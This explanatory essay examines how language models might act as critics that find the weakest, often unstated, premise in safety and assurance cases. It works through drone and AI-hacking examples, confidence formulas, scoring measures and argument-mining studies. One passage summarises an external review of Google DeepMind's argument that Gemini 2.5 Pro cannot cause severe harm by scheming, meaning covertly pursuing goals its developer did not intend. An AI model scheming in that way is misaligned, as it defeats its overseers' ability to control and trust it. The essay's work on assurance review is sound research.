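# Using language models to locate the weakest assumption in a safety case

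## Safety cases, their assumptions and the documents that contain them

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and medical devices, and since 2024 researchers and some AI developers have been adapting the practice to advanced AI models. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any property a system must have, such as security or reliability, so every safety case is also an assurance case.

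All such arguments rest on premises that they do not prove. Some premises are stated in the text, where a reader can question them. Others are unstated, often because they seemed too obvious to mention. A language model could in principle read the whole argument and identify the premise most likely to make it fail. How hard that is depends a good deal on what safety cases look like and where their premises are found.

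### From a reactor fire to AI models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, after which the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. Most recently, safety cases were extended to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the company that builds or runs the system must argue that it has met that goal. The rationale is that the company knows its system best and that detailed rules lag behind fast-changing technology.

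This means that the party seeking approval also makes the argument for it. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review warned that a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues also concede that robust evidence for safety cases as a regulatory method is lacking, and that industries adopt them because the approach looks sound. If so, much of a safety case's value must come from someone seriously trying to find its flaws.

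The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began working on safety cases in 2024. It judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities needed for the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so developers could argue from capability tests alone. Stronger models would need other kinds of argument, and each developer could build a case to fit its own technical approach. AISI noted that Anthropic had sketched a requirement for "affirmative cases" and that Google DeepMind's planned measures included a safety case tested by a red team (people whose job is to break the safeguards). It also acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for much stronger models, because the author would have to make assumptions about the results of future experiments. AISI therefore started with sketches, in which some premises concern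 experiments that nobody has run.

### How an argument is laid out

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tests a language model using the claim "The sUAS has enough battery charge to complete its mission", where sUAS stands for small uncrewed aircraft system, a drone. The doubt about this claim is "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate." Suppose that the evidence for the claim is a monitor reading of 90 per cent before take-off, and that the flight plan calls for 60. The reading supports the claim only if it matches the charge in the battery, an assumption that is easy to leave unstated because the step from reading to claim seems obvious.

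Two notations dominate. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes the plainer one, which Adelard, a safety consultancy, developed itself. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a reference to a test or report, and an argument node between them explains the approach. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s and has its own words and shapes for much the same things. Its reference text is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain. In GSN, arrows with solid heads mean support and arrows with hollow heads attach context. The drone argument comes out like this:

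| Part of the drone argument | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The drone has enough charge to complete its mission | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Compare the measured charge with what the flight plan needs | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The monitor's reading before take-off | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| The monitor is accurate | Assumption (oval marked "A") | Claim marked as an assumption |
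| Unless the monitor is inaccurate | Challenging goal (dashed arrow to its target) | Defeater (in newer versions) |

Nothing in either notation forces an author to write down that the monitor is accurate. Adelard makes the argument node optional, and allows a direct link where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. The premise that licenses the step from evidence to claim can thus disappear exactly where the author finds it obvious. Such a premise is a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work heavily influenced GSN. (Toulmin's usage is a little wider: Macmillan's *Identifying elements of an argument*, a textbook chapter, glosses his warrants as the assumptions, stated or unstated, that underlie an argument.)

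An assumption is a premise that the argument needs but does not support. SCSC defines a stated assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The author has chosen to leave the point unsupported and has told the reader so. Adelard adds that authors can use explicit assumptions to flag uncertainty or to show that another party is dealing with the point.

An author can rely on an unstated assumption without having decided to, which makes it harder to find than a stated one, but SCSC's list of common drafting errors gives some idea of where to look. An author may list "System has no common mode failures" (no single fault that disables several parts at once) as background context even though the argument depends on it. An author may also put a claim in the description of a strategy, where the notation provides no way to support it. SCSC also warns of "leaps of faith", such as concluding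 that a factory press is acceptably safe solely because it has a cage around its drive belts.

### Defeaters, and when doubt may stop

A defeater is a doubt or counter-argument that, if it holds, undermines part of the case. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself, for example with a voltmeter reading that shows the drone's battery is half empty. An undercutting defeater attacks the step that leads to the claim, as the doubt about the monitor does. The battery may well be full even if the monitor is broken, but the monitor's reading is no longer a reason to think so. SCSC's example is a driver doing 80 miles an hour, who must be breaking the speed limit unless the road is private. Usage is unsettled. The standard itself uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in two different ways, according to one of its footnotes, so a model asked to sort defeaters by type needs to be given a definition.

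Looking for unstated assumptions is largely the same as looking for undercutting defeaters, because negating an undercutting defeater gives an assumption. For example, "unless the monitor is inaccurate" becomes "the monitor is accurate". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives a second drone example, in which the claim is that the aircraft can fly safely in current wind conditions and the doubt is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The claim presumably assumes that the wind where the drone flies is similar to the wind where it was measured.

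*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, sets the most demanding standard for when the search can stop. It requires indefeasibility, which means that the case's authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small residual doubts are tolerable if the authors have examined and consciously accepted them, but doubts that nobody has thought of ruin the case.

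Bloomfield and Rushby want each reasoning step to be deductive, so that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. Where the subclaims don't guarantee it, the author states the missing assumption as a "side claim" and then has to support it. For the drone, one side claim would be that the flight plan's energy estimate allows for headwinds and detours. An author who cannot yet name the missing assumption puts in a placeholder, "something missing here", which stays on the diagram as a reminder.

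For evidence, they ask whether it would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they like, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence *e* given the claim *c* with its probability given the opposite, ¬*c*:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

With invented numbers, a working monitor might show 60 per cent or more in 95 of 100 cases where the battery has enough charge and in 5 of 100 where it does not, which gives a measure of 0.9. A monitor stuck at 90 per cent gives the same reading either way, so its measure is zero. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using real figures and use "low", "medium" and "high" instead.

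In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat a doubt as a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. A single doubt makes the node it points to count as unsupported, and that status propagates up to the top-level claim, so the case stays unfinished. Someone must then confirm the doubt and repair the case or the system, refute the doubt with a small separate argument, or accept it as a negligible risk. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow a finished argument to end only in evidence, assumptions, accepted risks or other completed cases.

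The supporting software treats argument steps as sound, and assumptions with a stated justification as true, until someone attaches a defeater. A diagram with no defeaters may therefore mean only that nobody has looked for faults. Every false alarm from a model critic, a language model asked to find faults, also makes work for the person who has to refute it.

SCSC is less strict about where to stop. It regards assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and it warns that a determined critic can in theory always find another undercutting argument. The disagreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is small, since they require only that no *credible* doubts remain. Much then depends on which doubts count as credible, and both schemes need human judgement to decide that.

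### What a model might have to review

Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, borrow their form from engineering assurance cases, which are the best-documented kind. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template for cyber misuse. The template's top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support this: the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. In Assurance 2.0, this step needs a side claim that the two subclaims together cover the whole top-level claim. Neither seems to cover an AI agent that wrecks a network by accident, but whether that is a gap depends on whether "cyber risk" includes accidents.

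Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template puts evidence directly under the subclaim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. More broadly, they object that frontier AI safety cases mostly defend the decision to deploy by citing tests on a finished model, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that process. On their account, a safety case may therefore omit premises about how the developer trained the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines a template as a reusable blueprint for concrete cases, so a premise missing from the template will also be missing from each case built on it unless someone notices.

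AI developers also publish documents that do part of a safety case's work without its form.

| Document | Purpose | How much of the argument is on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering assurance case | Argue that one system is acceptable in one setting | Most of it, if the authors used GSN or CAE; less in prose |
| Frontier AI safety case | Argue that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of some kind | The main claims; steps from evidence to claim may be thin |
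| Risk report | Argue how large a given risk from a developer's models is, and why | The conclusion and main reasons, in prose, with warrants scattered or absent |
| System card | Report the tests and safety assessment of a model | Much evidence, less of the reasoning from results to verdict |
| Scaling policy | Tie safeguards and deployment decisions to model capabilities | The rules, with less on why they would be enough |

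A system card might report that a model failed a set of hacking tasks. A reader who concludes from this that the model could not help a real attacker is assuming that the testers drew out everything the model can do. A scaling policy assumes that tests will catch a dangerous capability before it does harm and that the safeguards will be ready by then.

When a safety case is written in prose, the reviewer must first reconstruct its argument. SCSC recommends marking the claims, assumptions and evidence in coloured highlighter, working out the links between them, and redrawing the whole argument in GSN before judging it. Reviewers call this "industrial archaeology". A person or model rebuilding an argument has to supply some of the missing steps, and may then find fault with a premise that the original argument never relied on.

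### How people review a case

In 2007 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, set out the review process that SCSC now recommends. It has four stages, each harder than the last. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks its form for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and stray evidence. In the third stage, the reviewer checks whether the authors have explained enough for a reader to follow each step. In the fourth, called argument criticism and defeat, the reviewer judges whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion. SCSC adds an audit to confirm that the cited evidence exists and supports the claims.

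SCSC lists properties to probe in the last of Kelly's stages, including dependency, relevance and robustness. A second estimate of the drone's charge adds little if it comes from the same monitor as the first. A test on an earlier model of battery may not be relevant, and a margin of one per cent is not very robust. According to SCSC, thinking of counter-evidence is one of the most difficult parts, because the search has no natural end and the reviewer needs extensive domain knowledge to see that something is missing.

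*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, where a safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may comment mainly on presentation. They also tend to know less about the system than the people who wrote the safety case.

People who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what they already believe. Bloomfield and Rushby consider review by competent outsiders a good defence, but say it usually happens only occasionally and mostly late in the process. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to challenge safety cases for frontier AI with the explicit goal of finding flaws. These outsiders would have less guidance than reviewers in the car and aviation industries, where published standards define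 how much assurance is enough. Gohar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that, even in engineering, people record defeaters in an ad hoc way and reviewers often lack the rationale behind an assumption.

A language model is therefore appealing as a reviewer, because it can read a long document in minutes and reread every draft, and it has no job that depends on the system's approval. SCSC suggests that software could do some of the checks on form, but criticism and defeat also require knowledge of how the system works. For example, the drone claim mentions only a charge and a mission, so a reviewer has to know how drones measure their charge to think of the battery monitor.

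## What makes an assumption the weakest, and how to score a search for it

A reviewer may notice that the drone's safety case assumes, without saying so, that the battery monitor works. That assumption isn't necessarily important, because the monitor may almost never fail, or the drone may land by itself when the battery voltage drops. Finding the weakest assumption involves several tasks, and a critic can be good at some and poor at others.

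### Four tasks

Take an invented safety case for an AI model. Its top-level claim, T, is that the model cannot give attackers serious help with hacking, and the evidence is a low score on a set of hacking tasks. The argument works only if all of the following hold:

- A: the tasks resemble what real attackers need to do.
- C: the model that the developer tested is the one it deploys.
- D: the tests drew out the model's full ability.
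- The score is right, because either the automatic grader marked the answers correctly (B) or the people who rechecked its marks caught its mistakes (E).

D is the only unstated premise. A critic looking for the weakest premise has to reconstruct the unstated ones, identify which premises are doubtful, rank those by their effect on the conclusion, and justify the ranking.

A model can succeed at one task and fail at the next. It might reconstruct D along with thirty other premises, such as that the testers' computers worked, without showing the reader which one to examine. It might detect that the grader is erratic and report B as the most doubtful premise, without noticing that the recheck makes B nearly harmless. It might even rank D first for a bad reason. Complaints that testers failed to draw out a model's abilities are common in writing about AI safety, and a critic that always makes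 this complaint will sometimes be right. A justification has to cite something specific to this safety case, for example that the testers gave the model they were testing one attempt at each task and no tools.

This division predates language models. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method for examining an organisation's plans, and explains separately how to identify load-bearing assumptions, identify vulnerable ones and rank those that are both. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would overturn or greatly weaken the conclusion, and vulnerable if plausible events could break it. Reconstruction matters here too, because unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making, according to RAND, the research institute that hosts a summary of the book.

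*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) does some of this work on a real case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The reviewers spelled out the theory behind the argument, that a scheming model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation. They then looked for counterexamples. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes, without anyone needing stealth. A specific counterexample like this justifies a doubt in a way that a general worry about stealth would not.

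### A definition of weakness

The weakness of an assumption X is the gain in confidence in the top-level claim if X became certain:

weakness of X = P(T | X) − P(T)

P(T) here is the confidence that the argument gives to T. (A badly tested model may still be harmless, but the tests are then no reason to think so.) Suppose that the five premises are independent and have the probabilities in the table below. The score is right unless the grader and the recheck both fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98. Then:

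P(T) = 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.98 ≈ 0.768

| Premise | Probability | Gain in P(T) if certain | P(T) if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the tasks are realistic | 0.95 | 0.040 | 0 |
| C: the tested model is the deployed one | 0.97 | 0.024 | 0 |
| D: the tests drew out full ability | 0.85 | 0.135 | 0 |
| B: the grader is correct | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.705 |
| E: the recheck catches mistakes | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.627 |

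The weakest premise is D, although B is the least probable. A little algebra shows why:

weakness of X = (1 − P(X)) × (P(T | X) − P(T | not X))

The definition multiplies Dewar's two properties. The first factor is how doubtful the premise is, and the second is how much of the conclusion depends on it. If A, C or D fails, the whole argument fails, and D is the most doubtful of the three. B is more doubtful than D, but its failure would lower confidence in the conclusion by only about 0.08, because the recheck can catch the grader's mistakes.

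Leaving D out of the written case has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1. A reader who multiplied the stated premises' probabilities would get 0.903, which is too high by exactly D's weakness. A critic that ranked only the stated premises would correctly choose A as the weakest of them, but would miss D, whose weakness is more than three times as large.

Barrett and colleagues rank doubts in much the same way. Their example is a fragment of a cyber misuse safety case, which claims that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Multiplying their seven illustrative probabilities gives a confidence of 0.17 in the claim. One doubt is that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it would raise confidence in the evidence for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the claim to 0.25. Refuting another doubt, that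 executives under pressure would ignore the shutdown protocol, would raise confidence in the claim only to 0.20. The main difference from the definition above is that refuting a doubt makes a premise more probable but not certain.

Barrett and colleagues decide which doubt a team should investigate first by adding the gain to the probability that the doubt is correct, then dividing by the effort needed to settle it. With equal weights, the doubt about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the doubt about shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. This score is useful for scheduling work, but it would be a poor measure of weakness because the gains are much smaller than the probabilities. A doubt with a probability of 0.75, an effort of 0.6 and no effect on the claim would score 1.25 and rank above the doubt about shutdown. Barrett and colleagues point out the difference in scale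 and advise teams to check how much the weights affect the order.

### Objections to the numbers

None of these probabilities comes from a measurement. In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques and constructed examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. The inventors had mostly supported their techniques with a worked example that gave a sensible answer, but Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies.

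One of the few experiments they found, by Cyra and Górski, asked 31 master's students to judge steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same conclusion twice from the same premises, the two answers typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. Practitioners are wary too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. (Barrett and colleagues also tried using copies of a language model in place of human estimators.)

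Multiplying probabilities also penalises thorough authors. For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, each of its seven components would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. Every added premise lowers the total, so an author who forgets D gets a higher total than one who includes it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such figures are useful for comparisons and "what if" exercises but should not be trusted as absolute values.

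Finding the weakest premise only requires comparing premises, so poor estimates are often good enough. In the invented case, D stays the weakest as long as its probability is below that of A, which is 0.95. Two experts who put D at 0.6 and 0.9 would disagree widely about whether to deploy the model but still agree on what to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that people writing a case could use deliberately exaggerated values while it is unfinished, such as 95 per cent for high confidence and 5 per cent for low, to see where the largest effects are.

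A single probability also doesn't distinguish a premise with mixed evidence from one that nobody has examined. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. It varies the opinion about one assumption from full belief, through 0.6 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, to total disbelief. As confidence in the assumption falls, the top-level claim becomes less probable and the estimate of that probability becomes less certain. For a premise like D, which the safety case's authors never considered, high uncertainty seems a more accurate entry than 0.85.

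Dependence between premises is a more serious problem because it can change the ranking. Suppose the people who recheck the grader's marks use the same faulty answer key, so that the recheck fails only when the grader has failed too. Although the individual probabilities stay the same, the probability that the score is right drops from 0.98 to 0.90, and P(T) drops to about 0.705. Certainty about B would now add 0.078 to P(T) instead of 0.016, which moves B from joint last place to joint second, ahead of A.

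Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now advise against simply multiplying subclaims' confidences as a general method. They show that when three subclaims have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, confidence in the parent claim can range from 0.55 to 0.997. The low figure is the worst case when the parent claim needs all three subclaims. The high one applies when each subclaim independently removes doubts about the whole claim.

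In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. But Bloomfield and Rushby assign only 90 per cent confidence to the side claim that the methods are different enough, which lowers the total to about 89.5 per cent. The side claim is the weakest assumption by the definition above, because certainty about it would add almost 10 percentage points, while certainty about the test result would add less than half a point. Authors tend to leave out this sort of premise, that two pieces of evidence are independent.

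The definition also cannot rank a hazard that nobody listed. The invented case concerns hacking, so it could reach 0.99 without showing whether the model helps people make weapons. Barrett and colleagues say their own fragment considers only monetary harm. An author can add the premise "the list of hazards is complete", but then has to estimate its probability and decide how it affects the total.

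The choice of formula can greatly change where an assumption ranks. Graydon and Holloway took an argument over a list of hazards and, using the technique's own formula, cut confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90 to 86 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the list, so their result falls from 89.9 per cent to almost nothing. The list's completeness would therefore rank near the bottom under the first formula but could rank at the top under the second.

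Averaging causes a similar problem. If an argument supports 0.95 confidence that each of nineteen hazards is handled, but only 0.05 for a twentieth, the average is still about 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should reject such an argument as unsound before doing any calculation. This seems right for a bad subclaim that the argument states, but it doesn't help reviewers notice a missing one.

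### Ranking without numbers

Every route to T passes through A, C and D, while B has a fallback. From this structure, a critic who thinks that D is more doubtful than A and C, and that the fallback is a good one, will pick D as the weakest assumption without needing any probabilities. The structure doesn't settle which assumption comes second, because A is only slightly doubtful but the argument fails without it, whereas B is much more doubtful but would do little damage if false. To compare them, the critic needs at least a rough idea of how good the recheck is.

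Barrett and colleagues apply judgements of this kind before they score any doubts. They put doubts about a reasoning step first, then doubts that would require restructuring the argument or changing much of the system, and give numbers only to the rest.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose different questions. Is the argument coherent? Is it based on evidence and fact? Does it agree with what outside sources report, and if not, can its authors explain the difference? They also ask reviewers to look for "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision. D is a good candidate because no test draws out everything a model can do. Taken literally, D is false, so a reviewer should ask whether the tests came close enough for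 the decision to deploy. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one of them a fictional robotics company, and found that it prompted changes to the system and the argument. They did not test whether it identifies the right weakness.

Estimating probabilities may still be useful, even if the resulting numbers are not. In the DeepMind review, the two people who weighed the evidence with probability measures found this valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they had no direct use for the results. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a calculation exposes a weak assumption. A program passes its tests, and the argument assumes without evidence that the test oracle, which distinguishes right output from wrong, is correct. In their model, an incorrect program would pass 33 per cent of the time, partly because of the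 poor oracle. Requiring good evidence that the specification is testable cuts this to 13 per cent. They admit that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and care more about the relationships between them.

### Measures for a search

To score a critic, researchers need to know which assumption is weakest. They can plant a flaw in a sound argument, use documents whose flaws were discovered later, or ask experts. Four measures then cover most of what matters, but a bad critic can score well on any one of them.

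| Measure | What it counts | How a bad critic can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Top-one hit rate | Cases in which the critic's first doubt is the weakest assumption | Always name a common weakness |
| Recall within the first k doubts | Share of the real flaws that appear among the first k doubts | Write vague doubts that cover many premises |
| False alarms on sound cases | Sound cases in which the critic reports a fatal flaw | Never report a fatal flaw |
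| Agreement with experts | Cases in which the critic and an expert choose the same premise | Repeat the field's usual worries |

The top-one hit rate most directly measures whether a critic finds the weakest assumption, but it treats all wrong answers alike. In the invented case, A has 30 per cent of D's weakness and B has 12 per cent, yet a critic that names either one scores zero. A critic also scores zero if it names the slightly stronger of two nearly tied premises.

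Recall within the first k doubts suits a reviewer who has time to investigate only a few, say five. Without a limit on k, a critic could achieve perfect recall by listing every premise. Comparing the result with chance also helps. If a case has 40 premises and one flaw, five premises picked at random will include the flaw 12.5 per cent of the time. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. The doubt "The evaluations may be inadequate" arguably covers A, B, D and E, so a generous marker would credit the critic if any of them turned out to be the flaw.

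Measuring false alarms requires sound cases, which are hard to find. One solution is to pair a flawed case with a repaired version and ask the critic, for each, whether any doubt is serious enough to overturn the conclusion. A critic that objects equally to both versions has not detected the flaw, even if its objections are well written.

A model's agreement with experts is more useful as a reference point than as a target, and it should be compared with how often the experts agree with each other. If two experts choose the same weakest premise in 60 per cent of cases, a model that matches one of them in 55 per cent is doing nearly as well as a second expert. If the experts agree in only 20 per cent of cases, their choices are a poor standard for scoring the model. Agreement can also be high because everyone misses the same flaws, so planted flaws are a better test of whether a critic finds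 things that experts miss.

None of these measures covers justification, so someone has to read the critic's reasons and judge whether they are true of the case and whether they would support the ranking.

### What a clean report is worth

Recall and the false-alarm rate together determine how much a reader should learn when a critic finds nothing. Suppose 300 of 1,000 safety cases contain a fatal flaw, and a critic raises an alarm on 40 per cent of the flawed cases and 20 per cent of the sound ones.

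| | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Alarm | 120 | 140 | 46% |
| No alarm | 180 | 560 | 24% |

A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a fatal flaw from 30 per cent to about 24 per cent, which would hardly justify a different decision. An alarm raises it to about 46 per cent, so slightly more than half of all alarms are false. Still, an alarm is more useful than one would expect from that figure because, unlike a clean report, it names a premise that someone can check.

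Better recall and fewer false alarms help in different ways. If recall doubled to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20 per cent, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would fall to about 10 per cent. If recall stayed at 40 per cent and the false-alarm rate fell to 5 per cent, the chance of a flaw would be 21 per cent after a clean report and 77 per cent after an alarm. A developer who wants reassurance therefore needs a critic with high recall, while a reviewer with little time to follow up doubts gains more from a low false-alarm rate.

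Running a second critic is an obvious way to get more out of clean reports. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it will also pass 108 of the 180 flawed cases and 448 of the 560 sound ones. Two clean reports then lower the chance of a fatal flaw to about 19 per cent, and it would take eight from independent critics to bring it below 5 per cent. If the two critics always err on the same cases, the second report adds no information and the chance stays at 24 per cent. Real pairs of models presumably fall between these extremes, and two runs of the same model are likely to share more of their errors.

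## Argument-mining studies of missing premises

Argument mining is the part of language processing that finds arguments in text and works out which statements support or attack which others. Researchers in this field call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. The drone argument is an enthymeme if it doesn't state that the battery monitor is accurate.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, give two reasons why people leave premises out. Often the audience already accepts the premise, so there is no need to state it. Speakers also tend to leave out reasons that look weak. In one study they cite, Italian campaign slogans from 2006 implied contestable claims, such as that the Left would open the borders, and voters largely let them pass. The same claims met immediate resistance when pilot versions of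 the slogans stated them outright. A model that fills in every gap will probably produce many harmless premises, which may make the one that matters hard to find.

### Choosing between two warrants

Freely written premises are hard to score. In 2016, Boltužić and Šnajder asked annotators to write the premises missing from online debates, and the annotators' answers shared only 32 per cent of their words, according to Pastor and Oostdijk. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues turned the problem into a choice between two warrants. They collected comments from debates on the *New York Times* website and wrote two opposing claims for each debate. Crowd workers then marked which claim each comment supported and which passages gave reasons for it. One commenter argued that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws "for defense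 and instinct".

The workers wrote the missing warrant in two steps. They first imagined that the same reason supported the opposite claim, that declawing should be legal, and wrote a warrant that would explain why, "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed this sentence as little as possible to get a warrant for the original claim, "most house cats face enemies". A system is given the reason, the claim and both warrants, and has to pick the warrant that supports the claim. After several rounds of checking, 5,000 comments yielded 1,970 items.

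Reversing the claim helps people find a warrant because they have to look for circumstances in which the reason would support the opposite claim. For the drone, they would have to explain how the battery could read 90 per cent but be too empty for the mission, and a faulty monitor is an obvious answer. Habernal and colleagues note that the method also reveals a hidden weakness in the original argument, since anyone can now ask whether house cats really face enemies. For some arguments, though, the workers could only produce nonsense or a plain rebuttal.

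In a test, 173 people averaged 79.8 per cent, and those with extensive training in reasoning or argumentation averaged 90.9 per cent. The best program scored 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, concluded that cues in the wording accounted for the whole score of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its best result in 20 training runs was 77 per cent, only three points below the average person. They were suspicious because BERT had no obvious source for the knowledge of the world that the task requires, so they trained it on the warrants alone. Without a reason or a claim, a system should do no better than guess, but BERT still reached 71 per cent. Adding back only the reasons raised the best score by four points and adding back only the claims raised it by two, which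 together make up the remaining six points.

The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64 per cent of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61 per cent of the time. A program that chose the warrant with "not" in those items and guessed in the rest would score about 57 per cent overall. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were similar cues.

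Niven and Kao then balanced the test set by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. A word that points to the right answer in the original therefore points to the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent and its average to 50.

BERT is much smaller than current models, so these scores don't show what a model can do today. The fault in the benchmark still matters because researchers who plant flaws in safety cases may leave similar traces. If they always weaken a case by deleting a sentence, for example, a critic could learn to spot the awkward transition left behind. Two of Niven and Kao's checks would also be useful here. Researchers could show a critic the list of candidate assumptions without the rest of the case and see whether it still picks the right one. They could also pair each case with a near-copy in which a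 different assumption is the weakest, so that a critic that always names the same assumption is right in at most half the cases.

### Completing an argument in logic

Writing a warrant is harder than picking the better of two. In two 2026 papers, Feng and Hunter, computer scientists at University College London, have a language model write an argument's missing premises, then use logic to check whether they complete it. Their simplest example is the argument that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. The conclusion, *u*, does not follow from the report, *r*, until you add the premise *r* → *u*, "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella".

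The pipeline in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) works like this:

1. DeepSeek v3.2, a large language model, reads the stated premise and the claim and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program rewrites the graph as a logical formula.
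3. The pipeline compares the parts of the formulas and treats them as identical if their meanings are close enough. "A tiger is walking" can then support "a tiger is moving", which strict logic would not allow.
4. A solver tests whether the premises could all be true while the claim is false. If they could not, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested this on the warrant task and on ANLI, a set of short everyday stories in which something is missing between two events. From each, they took 250 items in which the claim should follow and counted how often the solver found that it did.

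| Premises added to the stated one | Stories (ANLI) | Warrant task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One from DeepSeek | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| A chain of two from DeepSeek | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| A chain of three from DeepSeek | 71.6% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek's premises helped much more than the human-written ones, which left about 70 per cent of the arguments in the warrant task unproved. Some of those arguments may be incomplete, since the crowd workers were not writing for a logic program. Still, a reviewer who treated every unproved step as a gap would probably get many false alarms.

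The improvement with longer chains is harder to interpret, because a program that always answered "it follows" would score 100 per cent on these items. Feng and Hunter also ran the pipeline on roughly equal numbers of good and bad completions. For this test they report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of "it follows" verdicts that are right with the share of good completions the pipeline recognises. With three-step chains, the best F1 was 0.67 on the stories and 0.58 on the warrant task. Always answering "it follows" would have scored about 0.67 on both.

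The translation into logic also ignores tense, which matters in a safety case. "The developer tested the shutdown protocol" and "the developer will test the shutdown protocol" have the same translation.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) extends the method to whole arguments, drawn as graphs in which statements support or attack one another. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of statements from a corpus of 112 short texts, split equally between supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs. The pipeline classified 42.6 per cent of the pairs correctly with no added premises, 51.2 per cent with one, and 55.5 per cent with a chain of four, but adding a fifth step lowered accuracy slightly.

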